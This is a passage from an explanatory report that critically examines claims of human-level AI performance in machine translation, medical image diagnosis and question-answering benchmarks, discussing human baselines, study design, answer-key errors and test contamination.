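This weakens Microsoft's result less than one might expect. Each system in the main comparison received at least 1,827 ratings, which gives a margin of error of about 0.065 standard deviations, or 1.4 points. That margin is too small, because three people scored each translation and the ratings may cover no more than about 600 different sentences. If the second and third scores for a sentence added no information, the margin would be about 2.4 points. After adjustment for strict and lenient raters, Microsoft's best version scored about a third of a point higher than the human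 translation. The human translation could therefore still have been better by one or two points, but the data rule out a large gap in how these raters scored these sentences.

A difference of one or two points may still matter. Human translations made by correcting Google's output scored only 1.2 points below those made from scratch, and Hassan and colleagues treated that difference as real.

To claim equality properly, researchers must decide before collecting data the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. Microsoft would have passed with a limit of three points but failed with a limit of one. More ratings would have made the result more precise, but the study's design is a more serious objection to the 2018 claim than its sample size. Raters who can't see the rest of an article won't notice an inconsistently translated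 name, however many sentences the study includes.

The AI Index entry says that Microsoft's system achieved "human-level quality". A corrected version would say that bilingual crowd workers, reading one sentence at a time, rated its translations about as accurate as one set of professional translations.

### What the contests show now

Läubli and colleagues responded to these criticisms in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They recommend using professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, and asking about fluency as well as accuracy. They also recommend not editing the human translation so heavily that it becomes less accurate, and using only texts first written in the source language.

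The WMT contest has since adopted much of this. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which the organisers used only texts originally written in the source language. They picked difficult texts when enough were available, and gave the raters the surrounding text. For most language pairs, the raters marked every error as minor or major before scoring each passage from 0 to 100. For the other two pairs, the score was a sum of penalties, so a perfect translation scored 0.

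The table covers the 15 pairs that had a human translation. "Tie" means that the difference was not significant.

| Language pair | Raters | Human | Best machine | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English→Icelandic | Professional | 87.5 | 77.6 | Human |
| English→Estonian | Professional | 83.1 | 78.8 | Human |
| English→Japanese | Professional | 89.2 | 85.8 | Human |
| Japanese→Chinese | Professional | −3.5 | −4.4 | Human |
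| English→Korean | Professional | −1.9 | −2.5 | Tie |
| English→Chinese | Professional | 82.1 | 88.4 | Machine |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | Paid crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 | Human |
| English→Maasai | Paid crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 | Machine |
| English→Bhojpuri | Paid crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 | Machine |
| English→Ukrainian | Paid crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 | Machine |
| English→Serbian | Paid crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 | Machine |
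| English→Russian | Paid crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 | Machine |
| Czech→Ukrainian | University | 90.1 | 92.9 | Machine |
| English→Czech | University | 84.5 | 88.7 | Machine |
| Czech→German | University | 82.8 | 90.7 | Machine |

The best machine translation beat the human one in nine language pairs, lost in five and tied in one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was usually the best system. This is far stronger evidence than Microsoft had in 2018, because the passages were longer, the texts were harder and the organisers were independent. The results strongly suggest that machines can match a professional translation of an ordinary text between major languages.

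The differences between raters are a reason for caution about any stronger conclusion. The human translation came first or tied in five of the six pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but came first in one of the nine pairs rated by a paid crowd or university annotators. Critics of the 2018 study would have predicted this split, which would turn up only about once in 90 times if the results had nothing to do with the raters.

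It isn't proof, because the languages differ as well. Professionals happened to rate Icelandic and Estonian, in which machines have less text to learn from, and they also rated machines well ahead in English→Chinese. The one human win with crowd raters is less impressive because many systems wrote standard Arabic when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Having professionals rate the Russian and Czech translations again could settle the matter.

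Some of the ratings were also weak evidence. One person did all the rating for both English→Czech and Czech→German. The two raters for English→Ukrainian averaged 0.3 seconds per source word, or 200 words a minute. That is about as fast as people read for pleasure, and in that time the raters also had to read the translation and mark its mistakes. However, Kocmi and colleagues found that a language pair's rating speed didn't predict how well its raters agreed. For Maasai, even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100 and the raters barely agreed, so the machine's higher score there isn't evidence that it translated better.

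Serbian is the only crowd-rated pair that was checked again. A machine-translation researcher with experience of human translation found words that don't exist in Serbian but that no rater had marked, and correct passages that raters had marked as wrong. The researcher then re-rated 40 documents and also marked passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic. These made up about 4% of the human translation, 3.5% of Gemini's and 1% or less of GPT-4.1's. Gemini still came out clearly ahead, but the human translation now looked about as good as the second- and third-best machines, so the careless first ratings were probably unfair to the human translator.

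Scoring translations by counting errors also favors machines. Fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text in the contest, even though literary translation is supposed to be hard. Kocmi and colleagues offered two explanations: they hadn't selected the stories for difficulty, and a translation can have no marked errors and still fail to capture the author's voice.

The 2025 contest had no Chinese→English pair, so it can't update Microsoft's claim directly. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, report how human translations placed in earlier contests, using only ratings in which people marked and classified each error. In Chinese→English in 2023, the human translation came 12th out of 16. By this measure, machines had passed the human reference within five years of Microsoft's announcement. But the 2023 reference was weak, as the 2017 contest's reference had been. Raters found at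 least one error in 87% of its passages, compared with a median of 32% for the human translations in all the contests in the study.

Kim and colleagues concluded that human references are no longer the best translations available. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The 2025 results interrupted this trend, as the human translation came first in Japanese→Chinese, where it had come second in 2024. However, the texts had changed, and presumably the translators had too. The translator's effect on the ranking is clearest when two people translate the same text. In English→German in 2024, one human translation came 6th out of 19 and the other 9th, so the human rank could differ by three places depending on which one the organisers called "the human".

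The contest has kept growing. For the 2026 edition, raters marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the same year's entries with a language model as the judge. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft had an average rank of 1.3, better than any machine, while those that people made from scratch averaged 13.3.

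These ratings come from a program, which may simply score text higher when it still resembles machine output, so human raters would have to confirm the result. If they do, it would reverse Microsoft's 2018 finding, in which raters preferred the translation made from scratch to the corrected machine draft. Machine drafts have improved a great deal since then, and a translator who starts from a good one can spend the time fixing its errors. The best human translation to compare a machine with may then be one made by correcting a machine draft.

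## Diagnosis from medical images and case records

Three entries on the AI Index list are about diagnosing skin cancer, prostate cancer, and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. All three come from reader studies, in which people and a program judge the same stored images and no patient's treatment depends on the answers. The skin cancer study used a laboratory test to establish the correct answers, while the other two relied on further opinions about the same images.

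The skin cancer claim comes from Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2019) describe the prostate program in *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring*, and Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) describe the retinopathy program in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*.

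| | Skin cancer | Prostate cancer | Diabetic retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Three tests, of 135, 130 and 111 pictures | 331 microscope slides | 25,326 photographs of the retina |
| People tested | 25, 22 and 21 dermatologists | 29 general pathologists | 7 ophthalmologists, 5 nurses, 1 technician |
| What they went without | The patient's history, touch, the rest of the skin | More tissue sections, other stains, a colleague's opinion | Little, since they normally grade photographs |
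| True answer | Biopsy | One specialist's grade for each slide | Retinal specialists' verdict on most disagreements; otherwise whatever the grader and program agreed on |

### Skin cancer: one curve against many points

Esteva and colleagues took a Google network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and retrained it on about 127,000 pictures of skin disease. One test was to distinguish common skin cancers from harmless growths. They ran another test, distinguishing melanomas from ordinary moles, once with plain photographs and once with images from a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. For each picture, the dermatologists chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient.

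The researchers scored everyone on two measures:

**sensitivity = cancers flagged / all cancers**

**specificity = harmless lesions cleared / all harmless lesions**

A doctor who biopsies everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so neither number means much without the other.

The network gave each picture a probability of cancer, and a lesion was classed as suspicious if its probability was above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless lesions. The researchers tried every threshold and drew a curve of the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that the network could achieve. Each dermatologist gave one answer per picture and so appeared as a single point, and most of these points fell below the curve.

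A point below the curve means that at some threshold the network would have beaten that dermatologist on both measures. But that threshold may differ for each dermatologist, and the researchers could see the right answers when they drew the curve, whereas a clinic has to choose one threshold in advance.

The chart also showed the dermatologists' average, which is more misleading. Suppose a cautious dermatologist has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and a colleague who biopsies only when fairly sure has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose also that the network's curve passes through both of their points and through 85% on both measures. Neither dermatologist is worse than the network, but their average is 77.5% on both measures, well below the network's 85%. Because these curves bulge outwards, averaging people who differ in caution makes the group look worse than its members.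 That the network "outperforms the average of the dermatologists" is therefore weak evidence that it is better than they are. The individual points are better evidence, and they support the claim that the network was about as good as the dermatologists at this task.

A fairer method is to ask the doctors for probabilities too, and compare their curve with the program's. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* did this with patients who were about to have a biopsy. Curves are usually summarised by the area under them, which is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. The program scored 0.857 and the doctors 0.780, so its lead here didn't come from how the results were plotted. The researchers also set a threshold in advance, intended to catch 95% of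 melanomas. It caught 96.8%, but cleared only 37.4% of the harmless lesions.

Biopsy is the most trustworthy of the table's three sources of correct answers, but it affects which lesions are in the test. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them, and cancers made up between 25% and 64% of the pictures in Esteva's three comparisons. If half the lesions shown to a program with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity are cancers, 83% of the lesions it flags will be cancers. If only one in a hundred is a cancer, that share falls below 5%. Esteva and colleagues hoped that smartphones would bring such programs to the public, whose moles are nearly all harmless. They also wrote that the network still needed testing in a real clinic.

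The dermatologists saw only a picture, and a study by Holger Haenssle and colleagues, summarized in *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, gives some evidence of how much that matters. In that study, 58 dermatologists judged dermatoscope images alone and then again with clinical information and further photographs. Their specificity rose from 71.3% to 75.7% and their sensitivity from 86.6% to 88.9%, though the rise in sensitivity could have been chance. The program's specificity was significantly higher than theirs both times, so missing information explained only part of its lead.

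Programs of this kind are now in use. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports on DERM, which two British hospital trusts used to assess suspicious lesions. It caught 96% to 100% of skin cancers. An older version cleared fewer than half of the lesions that weren't cancer, and a newer one cleared 70% to 73%. Among patients with the two darkest skin types, only 94 lesions had a final diagnosis, and two of those were cancers. DERM caught both, but two cases are too few to estimate how many cancers it would miss in such patients.

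### Prostate cancer: agreeing with a specialist

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far the tissue under the microscope has lost its normal structure. The Gleason system expresses this as a grade group from 1 to 5, which helps doctors decide on treatment. The grading is known to be inconsistent, and in earlier studies pathologists disagreed on 30% to 53% of cases.

The AI Index correctly reports 70% accuracy for Google's program and 61% for American pathologists. An answer counted as accurate if it exactly matched the grade group chosen by a specialist in urological cancers. Three specialists divided the slides among themselves, with one grading each slide, and could read comments from at least three general pathologists before deciding. Nagpal and colleagues merged groups 4 and 5, which left four possible answers, and always answering "group 2" would have scored 40%.

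Ten of the 29 pathologists graded every slide. They averaged 64%, and the program beat eight of them. Most of the pathologists weren't prostate experts. Of the 20 who answered a survey, 16 saw no more than 20 prostate cases a month. The researchers dropped 20 of the original 380 slides because the specialist couldn't reach a confident diagnosis. That is reasonable when a study needs a true answer, but it removes some of the cases where a pathologist would most want help.

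In practice, a pathologist with a hard case can order another stain or ask a colleague. Nagpal and colleagues asked the participants to mark the slides for which they would have done this. The results were similar without those slides, so the lack of these resources probably doesn't explain the program's lead.

Patient outcomes are a better standard than a specialist's opinion, and the researchers had follow-up records for 320 patients. They calculated how often, of two patients, the one with the worse grade had the disease return or progress sooner, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.65, the general pathologists 0.63 and the specialists 0.69. The specialists' higher score supports the decision to treat them as the standard. The program's lead over the general pathologists was now very small, and Nagpal and colleagues called it only a trend. When they used the percentage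 of each tissue pattern instead of the final grade, the program scored 0.697 and the specialists 0.690. The program may therefore be about as good as a specialist at predicting the disease's course, but testing this would require many more patients.

### Diabetic retinopathy: from photographs to Thai clinics

Google's retinopathy program was compared with the 13 graders who examined photographs for Thailand's national screening programme, one from each health region. Seven were general ophthalmologists and the other six weren't doctors. Retinal specialists took part only as judges, so the AI Index is wrong about the comparison group when it describes the program as having "significantly higher accuracy than specialists".

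These people are still a very good human baseline, because the program would take over their work. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, fewer than half of whom were screened each year.

The program had a sensitivity of 97% for disease serious enough to refer, compared with 73% for the graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. About 12% of the photographs showed such disease, so in a thousand photographs the program would find about 28 more cases than the graders and raise about 21 more false alarms. That is worthwhile when a missed case can mean blindness. The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 91% across regions, so the program's advantage also varied a lot.

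The researchers' method for determining the correct answers made both the program and the graders look more accurate than they probably were. Two retinal specialists reviewed the photographs on which the grader and the program disagreed about referable disease, but only a small sample of those on which they agreed. For the rest, the researchers counted the shared answer as correct, even though both could have missed the same disease. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the sample to estimate the results of a full review. In that estimate, the program's sensitivity fell from 97% to 86% and the graders' from 73% to 61%. The program still detected more cases than the graders, but its estimated share of missed cases rose from 3% to 14%.

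The study also left out 4,595 photographs, 15% of the total, because the grader or the program rejected them as too poor to grade, but a clinic still has to deal with such patients. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported that the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images in its first six months at 11 Thai clinics. Some clinics had no properly dark room for taking the photographs, and slow internet connections made patients wait longer. When the system rejected an image, the nurse had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. This could mean a long journey and a day off work for the patient.

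The claim about the program's accuracy in reading photographs largely held up. In a prospective study in Thai primary care that Ruamviboonsuk's group published in 2022, the program caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while retinal specialists who reviewed the same photographs caught 85%. The difficulties that Beede's team found came from lighting, internet connections and referral rules, which the 2019 study wasn't designed to test.

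### Two reviews of the evidence

The systematic review *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) found 82 studies of programs that diagnose from medical images. Only 25 tested the program on data from outside the set used to develop it, and only 14 compared it with health professionals on the same outside data.

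In those 14 studies, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the programs and 86.4% for the professionals, and specificity was 92.5% for the programs and 90.5% for the professionals. Judy Mathias (2019) reported these figures in a news summary for hospital staff under the headline "AI equal to humans in medical diagnosis". The figures are compatible with equality, but their margins of error were several points wide, they come from about a sixth of the studies, and Liu and colleagues had taken the most accurate result from each study.

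*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined the methods of 81 non-randomised studies and rated 58 as having a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or analysis could have distorted the result. The median number of experts in the human group was four. In a group that small, one expert who is unusually good, bad or tired can shift the human baseline substantially. The three studies on the AI Index list were unusually thorough by this standard.

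Only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers set up the test before collecting the cases, and only six took place in a working clinic. Yet 61 abstracts claimed that the program was at least comparable to clinicians. Of these, 23 called it superior, and none of the 23 mentioned that further prospective trials were needed. Seven papers suggested that their program was ready for clinical use, although researchers had tested only two of them prospectively in a real clinic.

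Outsiders usually couldn't check the results either, because data were available for only four of the 81 studies and code for only six. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* says that nobody can reproduce the results of Esteva's study because the data were never released. This is partly unfair, since Esteva and colleagues restricted access to the training data but named two archives that hold their test images.

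Other reviews suggest that these weaknesses are widespread. *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, of which 98% were retrospective and 77 validated their results on outside data. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* covers only cancer programs that had passed an outside test, and their comparisons involved an average of 12 clinicians. That is better, but the number ranged from 1 to 109, so a few large studies may have raised the average substantially.

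### What happened in trials

A randomised trial can measure the effect of using a diagnostic program because it assigns patients by chance to care with or without the program. Nagendran and colleagues found only two completed trials, with opposite results.

One randomised trial enrolled 350 children at Chinese eye clinics and compared a cataract program with senior consultants. The program had diagnosed 98% of cases correctly in an earlier non-randomised test, but in the trial its accuracy was 87%, against 99% for the consultants. Its treatment recommendations were right 71% of the time, compared with 97% for the consultants. The program was three times as fast, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it despite its lower accuracy.

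The other trial, with 1,058 patients, tested a program that sounds an alert when it detects a polyp during a colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients with the program's help and in 20% without it. The trial didn't test whether the program was better than a doctor. Similarly, in dermatology, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* describes a trial by Han and colleagues in which AI assistance made clinicians more accurate and helped generalists most.

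MASAI, the largest trial in this area, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

The trial's results came out in stages, the latest in *The Lancet* in early 2026:

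| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do.

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily good. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, are more informative because they include those that the radiologists missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces them. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would count as no worse, and the whole confidence interval fell within that limit. Microsoft's translation study had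 set no such limit.

The MASAI trial is much better evidence for using AI in screening than any reader study. It does not show that AI alone performs at human level, though, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Language models and written cases

Language models had already done well on medical licensing exams, which give all the relevant facts in the question. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a harder test, for which Harsha Nori and colleagues turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The player sees a short description of the patient and then asks questions or orders tests, each at a price. A language model with access to the full report answers, and makes up plausible results for tests the report doesn't mention. Another language model judges whether the final diagnosis matches the published one.

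Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes one language model play several doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. Using OpenAI's o3, it solved 80% of the cases, or 85.5% with no limit on cost. Twenty-one American and British physicians averaged 20% on the 56 most recent cases. The tests MAI-DxO ordered cost about 20% less than theirs. By itself, o3 solved 79%, so nearly all the accuracy came from the model, and Microsoft's system mainly reduced the cost of tests.

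Microsoft barred the physicians from using colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, since a search might turn up the published case. But a doctor with a baffling patient would look things up or call a specialist, and these physicians were generalists facing cases from every branch of medicine. The 20% figure measures how well generalists working from memory diagnose some of the hardest published cases, so it is a poor estimate of how often doctors diagnose such patients correctly in practice.

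The choice of cases also limits the claim. The journal publishes cases that are unusual and instructive, so every patient in the set has something to find and few have a common illness. A doctor who suspected a rare disease in every patient with a headache would do well on this test but badly in general practice, where most headaches are harmless. The test measures something like sensitivity, but not specificity. Older cases may also have been in the models' training data, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because MAI-DxO did about as well on the most recent cases.

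In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, their output included a relevant condition 95% of the time. Participants using the models named one in at most about a third of cases, no better than the control group. They often left out important details, and sometimes they didn't pick out the right condition when the model's output included it. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

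## Question-answering benchmarks, from SQuAD to GPQA

Answers on a question-answering benchmark can be checked only against its answer key, whereas a biopsy can settle a disagreement between a dermatologist and a program. For some well-known benchmarks, crowd workers (people paid to do short online tasks) supplied both the key and the human baseline.

The table shows where six human baselines came from. Stanford HAI's 2026 chart comparing models with people includes all of these benchmarks except SQuAD 1.1 and GLUE.

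| Benchmark | People | How researchers got a score | Human baseline, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowd workers, about 24 seconds per question | One worker's answer checked against the others' | 82.3 exact match, 91.2 F1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowd workers, about a minute per question | Majority vote, 4.8 answers on average | 86.9 exact match, 89.5 F1 |
| GLUE | Crowd workers with 20 practice examples | Majority vote of five on a sample | 87.1 |
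| SuperGLUE | Mostly crowd workers with brief training | Mostly majority vote, often on a sample | 76.6 to 100, depending on the task |
| MMLU | Strong candidates in real exams | Estimate from exam results, with some guesses | 89.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Subject experts | Experts' answers to a selected set of questions | 81.2 |

### SQuAD and the headlines of January 2018

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has about 108,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write questions that a few words from the paragraph would answer. Other workers then highlighted the shortest answer they could find, for $9 an hour and at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. The researchers calculated the human baseline by checking the second answer to each question against the others.

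They used two measures. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

**F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)**

Suppose one worker highlights "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 67%, while the exact match score is zero. Most human "errors" were of this kind. A program could learn from nearly 90,000 training examples how many words crowd workers tend to highlight, but the people in the baseline had no such practice. A program's answer was also compared with one more reference answer, because the researchers had used one of the originals as the human response.

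*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human scores for SQuAD 1.1 as 82.304 for exact match and 91.221 for F1. The method is far too imprecise to justify three decimal places. The SQuAD team had measured human F1 at 90.5 on an earlier version, but *NewsQA* (2016) used a different method and reported 80.7. By that lower figure, machines had overtaken people by mid-2017, when the best system scored 84.7.

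In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba each announced a system that beat the human exact match score, with 82.650 and 82.440 respectively. Newspapers ran headlines saying that machines could now read better than people. On a test of 9,533 questions, the two leads came to about 33 and 13 questions, well within the margin of error of 0.8 percentage points on the human score. Both systems were still behind people on F1, where machines took the lead only in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). (That report wrongly describes the human test as multiple-choice.)

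The companies' programs had narrowly beaten one hurried worker per question at choosing the same words as other hurried workers. This was a large improvement on the 51% F1 of the first SQuAD program, but very weak evidence about reading in general.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested reading comprehension systems by adding a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. The sentence shared many words with the question but didn't change the right answer. To write it, they replaced some of the question's words with similar or opposite ones and invented an answer. Crowd workers corrected the grammar where necessary. For example, the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

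The average F1 of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and people's average fell from 92.6 to 79.5. This version of the test tried up to five sentences per question and kept the one that produced the worst answer, so ordinary carelessness lowered people's scores considerably. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems lost about 29. The systems evidently relied on matching words much more than people did.

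In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang noted that systems trained on similar examples were not easily fooled by this trick. They therefore built SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 questions that their passages don't answer. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it, then names a 1940 law, and the question asks for the treaty's name. A system that scored 85.8 on the old version scored 66.3 on the new one, where refusing every question would have scored 48.9.

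"Know What You Don't Know", the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, improved the human baseline by taking a majority vote of several workers' answers, and said the old single-worker method had probably underestimated people. Systems still overtook the new baseline in March 2019, about ten months after the first results.

### GLUE: twenty examples against 364,000

GLUE combines nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) had crowd workers practise on 20 examples of a task. Anyone who got at least 65% right could move on to the test, which had up to 500 questions. Five workers answered each question, and the majority decided. Pay averaged $17 an hour.

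The workers scored 87.1 overall, compared with 83.9 for the best system, but they scored lower on three tasks. The gap was largest on deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, where the workers had an F1 of 59.5 and the best system had 72.7. The system had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. Nangia and Bowman couldn't write short instructions that reproduced the labels, so the workers had to guess what the labellers meant by "the same". When BERT, a Google model, got only 500 training examples, its score fell from 72.1 to 51.2, below the workers' score.

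When the researchers counted only questions on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7, and BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5. Part of this is automatic, because unanimous answers are more common on questions that people find easy, but removing unclear questions probably helped too.

Nangia and Bowman rightly called their baseline conservative. On the grammar task, their crowd workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. A system that beats the crowd workers on GLUE has outscored people with a few minutes' training, which is reasonable to measure but doesn't justify calling the system superhuman.

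### How fair were the comparisons?

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined in detail the human baselines of SQuAD and SuperGLUE, two benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU). The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, but the researchers argued that the comparisons favoured machines.

On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only a sample of the test questions, while systems answered all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 of 3,245. A random sample doesn't favour either side, but one this small makes the human score imprecise. People scored 89.0 on those 100 questions, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and the best system led by only 3.4 points.

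Pay and training varied a lot among the workers whose scores served as human baselines. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports average pay of $23.75 an hour on the tasks for which it collected new baselines, and only workers who did at least as well as the median in training could continue. It reused older baselines for four other tasks, including a reading test called ReCoRD, whose workers earned $3.60 an hour. Low pay may well have made people careless, though nobody has tested this by paying another group more.

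The most serious problem was the answer key. In MultiRC, another reading test, one question is about what affects an object's motion. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who answers consistently gets one of them wrong. Machines also had their largest lead, 7.8 points, on MultiRC. On other tasks, the key follows conventions that a program can learn from training examples but a person may reasonably reject. For example, it treats "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" as establishing that there was no movie, although the speaker is asking.

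Declerck and colleagues looked for such errors in tasks where people had done suspiciously badly, so their examples don't show how common errors are overall. They also asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, using six items from a SuperGLUE task. For three of the six, the majority disagreed with the answer key. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate, but it is hard to see what a human score would mean on items where most people disagree with the key.

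Their recommendations include:

- training people properly and paying them enough to make an effort
- publishing who the people were, what instructions they received and how each of them answered
- keeping documents used in training out of the test, and replacing test questions from time to time
- mixing easy and hard questions deliberately, and having people judge answers that automatic scoring can't
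- asking both people and systems to explain their answers

Publishing individual answers is probably the most useful of these, because other researchers could recalculate the baseline or drop bad questions. Requiring explanations is harder to justify as a condition for claiming a better score because, as the researchers themselves pointed out, a system can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

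They found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but added that without better experiments, nobody could claim that people were still ahead either.

### From exam percentiles to experts

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without recruiting experts to take the test. For questions from real exams, they used the 95th-percentile score of human test-takers, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. For other subjects, they made what they called "an educated guess".

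Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the test to crowd workers, who scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-3, OpenAI's model that year, scored 43.9%. If they had used crowd workers as the human standard, as earlier benchmarks did, GPT-3 would have been above human level the day they published the test. Their higher standard is much more sensible for questions about law and medicine. But no individual could reach it in all 57 subjects, so a model that scores 90% has far broader knowledge than any person but is not necessarily better than a specialist in any subject.

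GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, used real experts. It consists of difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions, and people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question with full use of the web. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. (*Sanity Checks* describes these as flawed questions, which would put the blame on the test instead.)

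Researchers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If that rule had been applied strictly, the experts would have scored 100%. Their baseline is 81.2%, so the subset must include some questions chosen under a looser rule. Selecting questions that experts got right still raises the experts' score, and a new group of equally good experts would probably do worse on the same questions.

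### When the score is far above the baseline

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's o3 passed the expert baseline in late 2024 with 87.7%, and the best score for 2025 was 93%. These later scores are high enough that it now makes little difference whether the right human figure is 65%, 74% or 81%. The SQuAD leads of January 2018, by contrast, were so small that almost any improvement to the human baseline would have erased them.

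Errors in the answer key matter more at high scores. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty. Someone who knew every answer and matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions by luck would score about 95%, roughly five points above the human baseline. Scores higher than that start to reflect learning the key's mistakes, as on ImageNet.

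Error rates in individual subjects can be much higher. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the subject, but 91% when Gema and colleagues counted only the sound questions, so a faulty answer key can also understate how much a model knows.

The other danger is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the test and gets a share *a* of the remaining questions right, then:

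**score = m + (1 − m) × a**

A model that was only as good as the experts on GPQA Diamond, with *a* at 81.2%, would need to have memorised about 63% of the questions to score 93%. A little contamination can't explain a lead that large, though extensive contamination could. By the same formula, memorising less than 1% of the test would produce a lead the size of Alibaba's on SQuAD. (SQuAD's creators kept its test set private, so contamination is an unlikely explanation there.)

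MMLU is especially exposed to contamination because students collected its questions from free websites, and developers train language models on much of the web. A model may have seen a question and its answer without anyone trying to cheat. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, and suggested memorisation as a possible cause. The law result could also have arisen without memorisation. Some law questions are faulty because they don't say they are about American law, but a model that assumes they are can still choose the intended answer.

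A better test is to compare a model's scores on familiar and new questions. Declerck and colleagues cite an experiment by Patrick Lewis and others on a model that answered questions from memory. On one benchmark, it got 76% right when the questions overlapped with its training examples, and under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in them.

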